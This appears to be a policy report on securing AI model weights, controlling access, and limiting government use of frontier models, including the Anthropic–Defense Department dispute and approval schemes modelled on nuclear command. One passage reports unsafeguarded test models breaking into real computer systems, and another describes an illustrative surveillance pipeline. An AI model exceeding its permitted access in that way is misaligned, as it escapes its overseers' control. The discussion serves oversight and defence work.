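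| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Joint approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

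Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the files are so large. If the only connection out of a secure room carried one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days, and guards might notice in that time. But compression would shorten the copying, and a busy commercial service needs a faster connection to send its answers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would work without harming legitimate use.

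SL5 is meant to stop operations that Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, which means starting now on buildings and chips that take years to design.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside estimate, puts the leading developers at about SL3 in 2026. Their actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere," according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. If the estimate is right, the companies can probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

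Whether SL3 is enough depends on the capability. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, four leading developers said in 2025 that their best models might help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons. The developers relied partly on security to keep extremists from stealing the weights. SL3 is a reasonable goal against extremists, provided no state steals the weights and passes them on. But states are among those most likely to steal a model that is excellent at hacking or AI research.

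Anthropic has said more than most companies about its plans. In May 2025 it introduced measures to protect model weights from attackers other than states. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, notes that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve alignment and the security of its weights. The delay suggests that the company did not think its existing security was good enough for that model.

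Companies have a commercial reason to protect their model weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem. A theft would reduce the developer's lead, but other people would suffer most of the harm if the stolen model were used in an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to test their own defences regularly and report the kinds of weakness they found to a government agency. To check those defences independently, an agency could have its own team try to steal the weights.

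Governments could help most with vetting staff. A company can interview an applicant's references, but it cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy service. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. A state can help without taking custody of the models, as it does when it clears employees of private defence contractors.

### Two failures of public custody

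The US government has lost control of a weapon-like computer program before. The NSA found a flaw in how Windows computers share files and built a tool, EternalBlue, that used it to take over machines remotely. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the health service's 236 trusts, and auditors estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled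 appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. While looking for the source, investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home what prosecutors said was at least 50 terabytes of data over some 20 years. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group. But if one contractor could remove that much data unnoticed, he could easily have taken a one-terabyte model.

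In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether agencies should report a software flaw to the maker or keep it for spying. The rules list the agencies that take part and the factors they must weigh. The government later disclosed that it had reported 39 flaws in 2023. This openness made agencies more accountable when they decide to keep a dangerous tool, but it did not make those tools harder to steal.

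The other case involves a public laboratory. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first concentrated on Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators eventually traced the spores to a flask at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher in charge of the flask, had sent the letters alone. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges.

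The case against Ivins therefore never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academies committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but concluded that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The FBI said more than 100 people had had access to the flask. Either one of the state's own defenders carried out the attack, as the FBI concluded, or the laboratory's records were too poor to rule its staff out. In 2009 an inventory at Fort Detrick found more than 9,200 vials that were not listed in the laboratory's database.

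Congress responded quickly to the letters. Since 1997, laboratories had been required to register only if they sent or received dangerous pathogens. A 2002 law extended registration to anyone who possessed these pathogens and required background checks on people with access to them. After the FBI named Ivins, the government added closer checks on people who work with the most dangerous pathogens.

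Both cases show that secrecy, guards and security clearances are not enough, though they don't show that companies are safer custodians, since private firms often lose secrets too. The theft of a model's weights would be harder to recover from than the theft of EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch blocked EternalBlue on any computer that installed it, but thieves could use a general-purpose model to search for new flaws after people fix the old ones.

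### The arithmetic of insiders

The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose 1,000 people can each copy a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%. The chance of a leak is therefore about 9.5% in one year and 39% over five years, even though nearly everyone is trustworthy.

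Now suppose the custodian sorts the 1,000 people into 500 fixed pairs, and copying the weights requires both members of a pair. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both members of any one pair are willing in the same year is 1 in 100 million. Across 500 pairs, the yearly chance of a leak falls to about 1 in 200,000.

That figure is far too low, because people influence each other. If a willing insider can persuade, pay or deceive their partner one time in ten, the yearly chance rises to about 1%. If partners approve half of all requests without looking at them, the chance is about 5%. A foreign intelligence service can also recruit both members of a pair.

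Giving fewer people access also lowers the risk. With 50 people instead of 1,000, the yearly chance of a leak is about 0.5% without pairing. If the custodian also pairs them, and a willing insider again wins over a partner one time in ten, the chance is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests that researchers use the weights through software that does not let them copy the file.

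A two-person rule also has to work in practice. After Edward Snowden took a large number of NSA documents in 2013, the agency promised to require two people for sensitive access. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not done so consistently. An auditor can look for approvals that arrive within seconds of a request, pairs who always approve each other, and former employees whose accounts still work.

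### Who gets access, and who decides

A custodian can safely let many more people use a model over the internet than copy it. These users do not have custody of the model, so if an approved user turns out to be a criminal, the custodian can close the account, though it cannot undo what the user has already done.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, Project Glasswing, through which it offered the model to defenders it had chosen. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

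According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly got past the restrictions on Mythos Preview on launch day, using access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

The model was reportedly used for more than defence. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later offensive operations. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk only months before. If the reports are accurate, knowing who was on the list of users was little help in predicting what they would do with the model.

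OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies more on applications than invitations. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for their security teams. Approved defenders get models such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes as a version of GPT-5.5 trained to be more permissive on security tasks. In April OpenAI said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The scheme reaches people whom Anthropic would probably never have invited, but an identity check doesn't reveal an applicant's intentions.

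The US rules for dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, are the closest public equivalent. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax or Ebola virus has to take these steps:

1. It registers with one of two federal agencies and names an official responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism.
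3. Inspectors visit before approving the registration and return regularly.
4. The laboratory keeps an inventory and immediately reports any theft, loss or release.
5. For the most dangerous agents, it also assesses whether each person is suitable and keeps watching for warning signs.

Anyone the government refuses can appeal, and anyone who keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison. Under these rules, most of the five questions about accountability have clear answers. Under both companies' schemes, by contrast, the company writes, applies and can change the criteria.

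Registration does not prevent every mistake. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army site in Utah working under these rules had for years sent live anthrax samples, which it believed were dead, to at least 86 laboratories. Checking every user would also be impractical for a product with millions of them. A similar system for AI would fit best where access is most dangerous, among people who can copy the weights of a listed model or use it without safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with several hazardous industries, also recommends tiers of access based on need and possibly on security clearance.

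One of Anthropic's own lapses shows what such a system could catch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated the models' answers used them without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. The contractors never had the weights, and the article does not report that any of them sought help with a weapon. But they had more dangerous access than paying customers did, apparently because nobody had treated leaving the filters off as a decision about access.

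Safety testers create a similar problem, since a good test requires a version without safeguards. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described three incidents in which such versions broke into real computer systems because an outside tester's practice environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models this way. Its June framework would legally require testers to have security in proportion to their access. The law should state that a government testing centre counts as a third party, so that this requirement applies to it too.

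### Favouritism, allies and small defenders

A company that chooses who may use a powerful defensive tool can favour organisations it has ties to. Amazon and Google were both Glasswing partners and major investors in Anthropic, but each runs so much of the world's software that any fair list would include it, so their inclusion does not prove favouritism. A better test would be whether Anthropic admitted a rival with equally important software, but outsiders could not check this because Anthropic published no list of the organisations it turned down. A government might instead favour political allies or large contractors. The remedy in both cases is to publish the criteria, give written reasons for a refusal, and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

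The June withdrawal order cut off foreign allies along with rivals, whereas the select-agent rules restrict access much more narrowly. Shutting out allies can backfire because countries share the same software. In 2017, British hospitals were among the worst-hit victims of an attack that used an American tool. The Cairo Review adds that when Washington restricts access at its own discretion, open models, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive to everyone else.

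Small organisations benefit indirectly when a large company fixes a program they use. A town's water company gets Microsoft's patches without joining any scheme, but it gets no help with the unusual control software that runs its pumps. The maker of that software may have ten employees and no contacts at an AI company. If such firms could apply for access through a trade association or a public cyber agency, the AI developer would not have to vet each one. An auditor could then check what share of approved users are small organisations, and how many of them use the model.

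### How long custody matters

These measures achieve less if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In the November 2026 passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones. Both estimates concern general ability, and the lag in a particular skill such as hacking may be longer or shorter. If Amodei's range applied to Mythos Preview, comparable Chinese models would appear between October 2026 and April 2027.

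Guarding a model that can hack mainly gives people time to repair software, so a government gains little from guarding it for six months unless repairs also speed up. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw WannaCry exploited 59 days before the attack, and many hospitals had still not installed it. For biology, the same delay could allow laboratories to improve their screening of DNA orders.

Barnett explains why it is so hard to regain control of a model once others have its weights. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, in a single cluster that is much harder to find. If a thief has passed the weights only to a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Even an honest developer has no reliable way to prove to a rival state that it has deleted a model.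 Barnett concludes that governments should keep the option of preventing anyone from training the most dangerous models.

A few chips can run a model, but not thousands of copies at once, so a gang with stolen weights would work more slowly than the original developer. The slower pace offers little protection when one useful attack is enough. The search that weakened HAWK cost about $100,000, which a successful criminal group could afford.

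Guarding a model matters longest when nobody else is close to reproducing its capabilities. Training methods also need guarding, because a leak would help others reproduce every later model sooner. Guarding one's own models offers no protection against a model that another state has trained in secret. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China's developers give only to the Chinese military.

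### Checks built into chips

Advanced chips are harder to copy than model weights, so some researchers want the chips to enforce part of the control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines several possibilities. A chip could report its location, which would help officials notice smuggling. It could limit how many other chips it connects to, so that small clusters could not be combined for a large training run. With offline licensing, it would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence.

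Chips can also protect weights directly. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues favour, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, and the chip runs only approved code. An administrator who copied the encrypted weights could not use them without the key. Current products fall short of this design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some protection, and chipmakers do not claim that their products are secure against an attacker who physically opens the hardware.

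None of these features would affect the many chips already in use, and a state that steals a model's weights may have enough of those chips to run it. The features also have to resist tampering by owners who can keep a chip in a laboratory for years. They are therefore more useful for slowing the spread of future models than for recovering one that has already leaked.

The same features could give a government too much power. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. An official who controls the licences could shut down the computers of a newspaper, a university or an ally by refusing renewal, without seizing them. A safer design would report only a chip's rough location or how much computing it had done, and keep the owner's data private. Several bodies could share the power to refuse a licence, so that no minister could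 use it alone, and a court could be allowed to order renewal.

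## Limiting what the government itself may do with the models

Good security keeps a model away from outsiders, but it does not limit a government that is an approved user. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who may order a model to do something and who may refuse. Two lawsuits put much of the dispute on the public record.

### How the dispute began

The court papers call the Defense Department the Department of War, the name the Trump administration has used since September 2025. Most of the history below is undisputed and comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

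US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of Defense had special versions called Claude Gov. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

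In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the dispute worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. The department took this as a hint that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not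 object to the use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 pm on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording.

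### The case for each side

The department's best argument is that it needs reliable tools, because commanders plan operations around them and cannot stop halfway to debate whether a task counts as mass surveillance. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception. A private company would then have decided whether part of an operation went ahead. Anthropic also trains restrictions into its models, and the department will need new versions whose refusals it cannot fully predict. Claude had already refused some requests from government users. The best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control, came from the ordinary commercial model, however, and Anthropic worked to fix them.

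Drawing on its knowledge of Claude, Anthropic told the department that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model the department was already running.

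The department could have broken the contract's terms without Anthropic finding out. This weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto over military operations, and it shows how little the contract protected anyone. Hegseth's announcement would also have forbidden a contractor that makes boots from using Claude for its payroll, and a worry about reliability does not explain that ban.

### Two courts, two answers

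The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under this statute on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the other court. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims, concluding that officials had retaliated against it for criticising them and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had backed away from its theory that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

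The second statute, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under this law during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) treated the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as evidence of the risk and held that the company's motives did not matter.

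The judges also disagreed about why the department had acted. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The department nevertheless signed a contract with it in 2025, and acted against it only when it refused the new term. That timeline is persuasive evidence that the refusal started the dispute, but it doesn't explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending the contract, or why Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press.

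Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the passages Bot Mutiny quotes, she reads "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and concludes that it means deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

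Since the two statutes differ, both rulings can stand, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the panel's reading is upheld, any developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain orders could face the same designation.

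### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it protects the red lines by giving the department access to the models only through the cloud, running its own filters, and having staff with security clearances work alongside the users.

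The published clause on weapons bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract freezes today's laws and policies, so that later changes cannot loosen it. But the reference to "Department policy" has no date. The only dated rule in the published excerpts is a directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in a sentence about testing.

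OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons need a model on board, which a cloud service cannot supply. That is true of a drone whose radio link has been jammed, but one with a good satellite link could receive decisions from a model in a data centre. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the red lines would hold.

OpenAI can block a military request as it arrives, which Anthropic could not do. If the department's main worry was a supplier with a veto, it chose the supplier with the more practical veto. But OpenAI conceded the phrase about lawful purposes, which Anthropic refused to do.

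### Why "lawful" settles less than it seems

The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret, and a court may never review their decisions. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Many of the relevant laws also restrict how an agency collects information but place far fewer limits on what it does with that information afterward.

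Take an invented case. A military intelligence office wants to know who is organising protests outside its bases.

1. *It buys the data.* Phone apps record where people go, and brokers sell the records. The office buys a year of them, covering ten million phones. Under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of such records. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the ruling as covering data it bought. Another statute stops phone companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers. The department's intelligence rules treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available.
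2. *It puts names to the phones.* The records carry advertising numbers instead of names. A model finds where each phone spends the night and matches the address to property records. The office already has all this data, so no warrant rule clearly applies. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires it to publish a notice describing the database, but people have no right to see classified files about themselves.
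3. *It builds profiles.* The model reads each person's public posts and notes whom they meet, where they worship and which marches they join. Here a rule does bite. The Privacy Act forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute permits it or the records fall within authorised law enforcement. The office's lawyers might claim the second exception, on the ground that they are protecting bases from crime.
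4. *It acts on the results.* The office sends the local police a list of 300 names. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce civilian law, but the military may often pass on information. Anyone the police arrest could challenge the arrest, provided they learn that the list exists.

If an analyst took two hours to profile one person, profiling ten million people would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 analysts. If a model did each profile for ten cents, the total would be $1 million. Labour costs once prevented this kind of surveillance, so legislators had little need to forbid it.

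Lawyers could defend most of these steps, which is why Anthropic was not satisfied with "any lawful use". After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause on 2 March that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through purchased data. On this point the contract is stricter than the statutes, although "deliberate" may still allow a search that starts with a foreigner and also picks up Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would bind every agency, whichever company supplied the model.

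### Four places to put a limit

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | How fast | Whether the public would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company and the department together | Days | Only if one of them publishes the wording |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Months or years | Yes, though officials may interpret it in secret |
| Executive directive | The defense secretary or deputy | Days | Usually, but perhaps not about waivers |
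| The model's training | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Days for fine-tuning, months for a new model | Only if the developer says so or outsiders can test it |

Contracts are quick to write, and OpenAI amended its agreement within days of announcing it. But the parties can loosen the terms just as quickly, and either side can walk away. The day after Anthropic publicly refused new terms, the department had another supplier. The people whom surveillance would harm are not parties to the contract and usually cannot enforce it.

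The most important executive directive is 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. OpenAI's contract cites the version of 25 January 2023, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that can cover a decision made hours before the weapon finds its target. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike, although people often assume that it does.

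The directive's main safeguard is a review in which two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that protect ships from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Since the secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote, Congress has required the department to report any change within 30 days.

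Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updated definitions. The question is becoming pressing because Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials now have deadlines for setting it up.

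A statute is the best place for the most important limits because it is the hardest of the four to change quietly. It is poorly suited to technical detail, which would be out of date before Congress revised the law. For example, a legislature could forbid bulk profiling of residents outright and leave the test methods for military models to a directive.

### Training a model to refuse illegal orders

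Some people may refuse a government's orders or tell a newspaper about them, so a large staff is a protection against abuse as well as a security risk. If an illegal programme needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, exposure is almost certain. If AI reduces the staff to 20, the chance falls to about 18%. A single model can replace hundreds of people, and its copies will tend to respond to an order in the same way.

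In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user insists, as a law-abiding employee would. They worry about "AI henchmen" that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them, and they consider the requirement especially important for agents that do government work. They also argue that the law can impose duties on an AI system without treating it as a person with rights.

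In practice, a model has only the information its user gives it, so it cannot easily check whether a warrant is real or a target is a soldier. An official could also split an illegal project into steps that each look harmless, as the protest case shows. A model that only followed the law might complete the first two steps in that case, because no law clearly forbids them. Training also fails if the government has the weights, since its engineers could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

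Critics object that when a model refuses a government order, its maker's judgement replaces the voters'. This objection applies strongly to some of Anthropic's training. The D.C. Circuit describes how the company teaches Claude to weigh harms and respect values such as privacy and political freedom, which no legislature has defined for this purpose. Officials have reason to resent a model that applies a company's idea of political freedom to an elected president's order.

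This objection is weaker against a model that refuses only clear violations of statutes, because elected legislators wrote the standard. The developer still decides what counts as a clear violation, but the government could take over much of that decision. A public body could publish the rules and a set of test cases, with secret variations, and forbid developers from adding hidden refusals. A model that refused an order would send it to a government lawyer, and a named official could then override the refusal in writing and take responsibility for the result.

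Requiring a second person's signature would create a record and give that person the chance to refuse, but it would not stop a determined president, who could find someone to sign. The requirement suits decisions that can wait an hour, such as whether to search citizens' records. A missile-defence system has only seconds to respond, so its limits have to be settled before anyone switches it on.

### How nuclear states authorise a launch

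US rules for launching nuclear weapons place unusually few limits on the president and strict limits on the crews. The president alone can order a launch. Advisers may join a call beforehand, but they have no vote. The president proves their identity with a code, and the order goes to the crews. In an underground launch centre, two officers must act together to fire a missile. The second officer guards against a rogue crew member but has no power to review the president's decision.

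Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, and in 2017 the general in charge of US nuclear forces said publicly that he would refuse one. But officers are not encouraged to express doubts. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

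Other countries spread the decision to use nuclear weapons more widely, at least on paper. In Pakistan, it belongs to a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs. Russia's president has the main say, but outside specialists think the system was built to involve the defence minister or the chief of the general staff as well. Outsiders can't be sure how either arrangement would work in a crisis.

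The president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike because the decision may have to be made quickly. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, leaving the president perhaps ten minutes to decide. Most reform proposals therefore restrict only first strikes. A bill first introduced in 2016 by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. They have reintroduced it several times, but it has never passed. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a less restrictive rule, under which the defense secretary would certify that a first-use order was authentic and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

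One person can order nuclear retaliation because there may be only ten minutes to decide. Few uses of AI are that urgent. Planning a cyberattack on a foreign power grid or building a database of citizens takes weeks, so the case for letting one person decide is much weaker. Rules that treat responding to an attack differently from starting something new would work for both nuclear weapons and AI.

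### More signatures for riskier uses

A graded scheme imposes few requirements on ordinary work and more as the possible harm grows. The table shows one version for the United States.

| Use | Example | Who must approve | When legislators hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Translating manuals, scheduling repairs | A supervisor, through a standing permission | Yearly totals |
| Sensitive | Searching foreign intelligence for named people | A senior official and an agency lawyer | Every three months |
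| Dangerous | Disabling a foreign power grid | The president, the defense secretary and the attorney general | Beforehand, or within 48 hours in an emergency |
| Lethal autonomy | A weapon that chooses human targets without approval for each strike | The same three, for each type of weapon and region | 30 days before first use |
| Domestic bulk analysis | Profiling residents from bought data | Nobody, unless a statute allows it; then the attorney general and a judge | Before it starts |

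Some of these limits already exist. US law requires the president to sign a written finding for covert action abroad and to inform the intelligence committees, normally in advance. The defense secretary must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations. Both rules apply whether or not AI does the work, so a scheme for AI could extend them.

The software that runs a model could enforce some of the approvals by blocking a dangerous task until two people had signed digitally, just as two officers must act together in a missile launch centre. A body other than the user would have to control that software. If the military ran the model on its own computers, it could order a technician to bypass the signature check.

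Requiring several officials to approve a use of the models adds less protection when one person can dismiss them all. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson resigned, and his deputy also refused and lost his job. The official next in line carried out the order. The refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but the whole country learned from them what Nixon was doing, and he soon had to accept a new prosecutor. When the public cannot see a use of AI, someone outside the executive has to learn of a refusal, so the scheme should require officials to report refused approvals to the legislature as well as granted ones.

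Notice to legislators does little if it arrives too late or reaches too few people. Covert-action law lets a president limit notice in extraordinary circumstances to eight congressional leaders, who can hardly consult experts about what they hear. A 30-day notice on autonomous weapons gives a committee time to hold a closed hearing and, if necessary, block funding.

### Signs that the limits are failing

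*Secret legal opinions* can change what a rule allows without changing its public wording. From 2006, a secret US court accepted that the records of nearly every American phone call could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations under a law on business records. The public learned of this only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme. Agencies could publish the number and general subject of their legal opinions on AI, and give cleared legislators the full text. A committee that learns of a new use but cannot see the opinion justifying it should assume that the opinion stretches the law.

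*Reclassification* moves a risky use into a category with fewer checks. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution did not apply. An agency could describe a targeting system as "decision support" because an officer clicks to approve each strike, even if the officer has five seconds to decide and almost never refuses. If the number of uses recorded as dangerous falls from 200 to 20 in a year while total use doubles, an auditor should take a random sample of the uses recorded as routine and check what the models actually did.

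*Limits dropped at contract renewal* are easy to miss because nobody announces the change. Anthropic's two exclusions became news only because the company refused to give them up. A supplier that agreed to drop them might have told no one. Companies can also drop their own pledges. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. A statute could require the department to send Congress the old and new wording whenever it changes a limit on use, and to publish whatever it does not have to keep secret. The statute should also cover replacement contracts with other suppliers, or the department could drop a limit by changing companies.

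## Overseeing the holder and preventing a seizure of power

A secret legal opinion or the removal of a limit from a contract is a useful warning only if someone outside the chain of command can see it and act on it. These overseers will mostly find ordinary problems, such as carelessness, waste or rules interpreted too loosely. The worst thing they may have to stop is an attempt to take power by the people who control the most capable models, because those people could remove the overseers if they succeeded.

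### How a few people could take over

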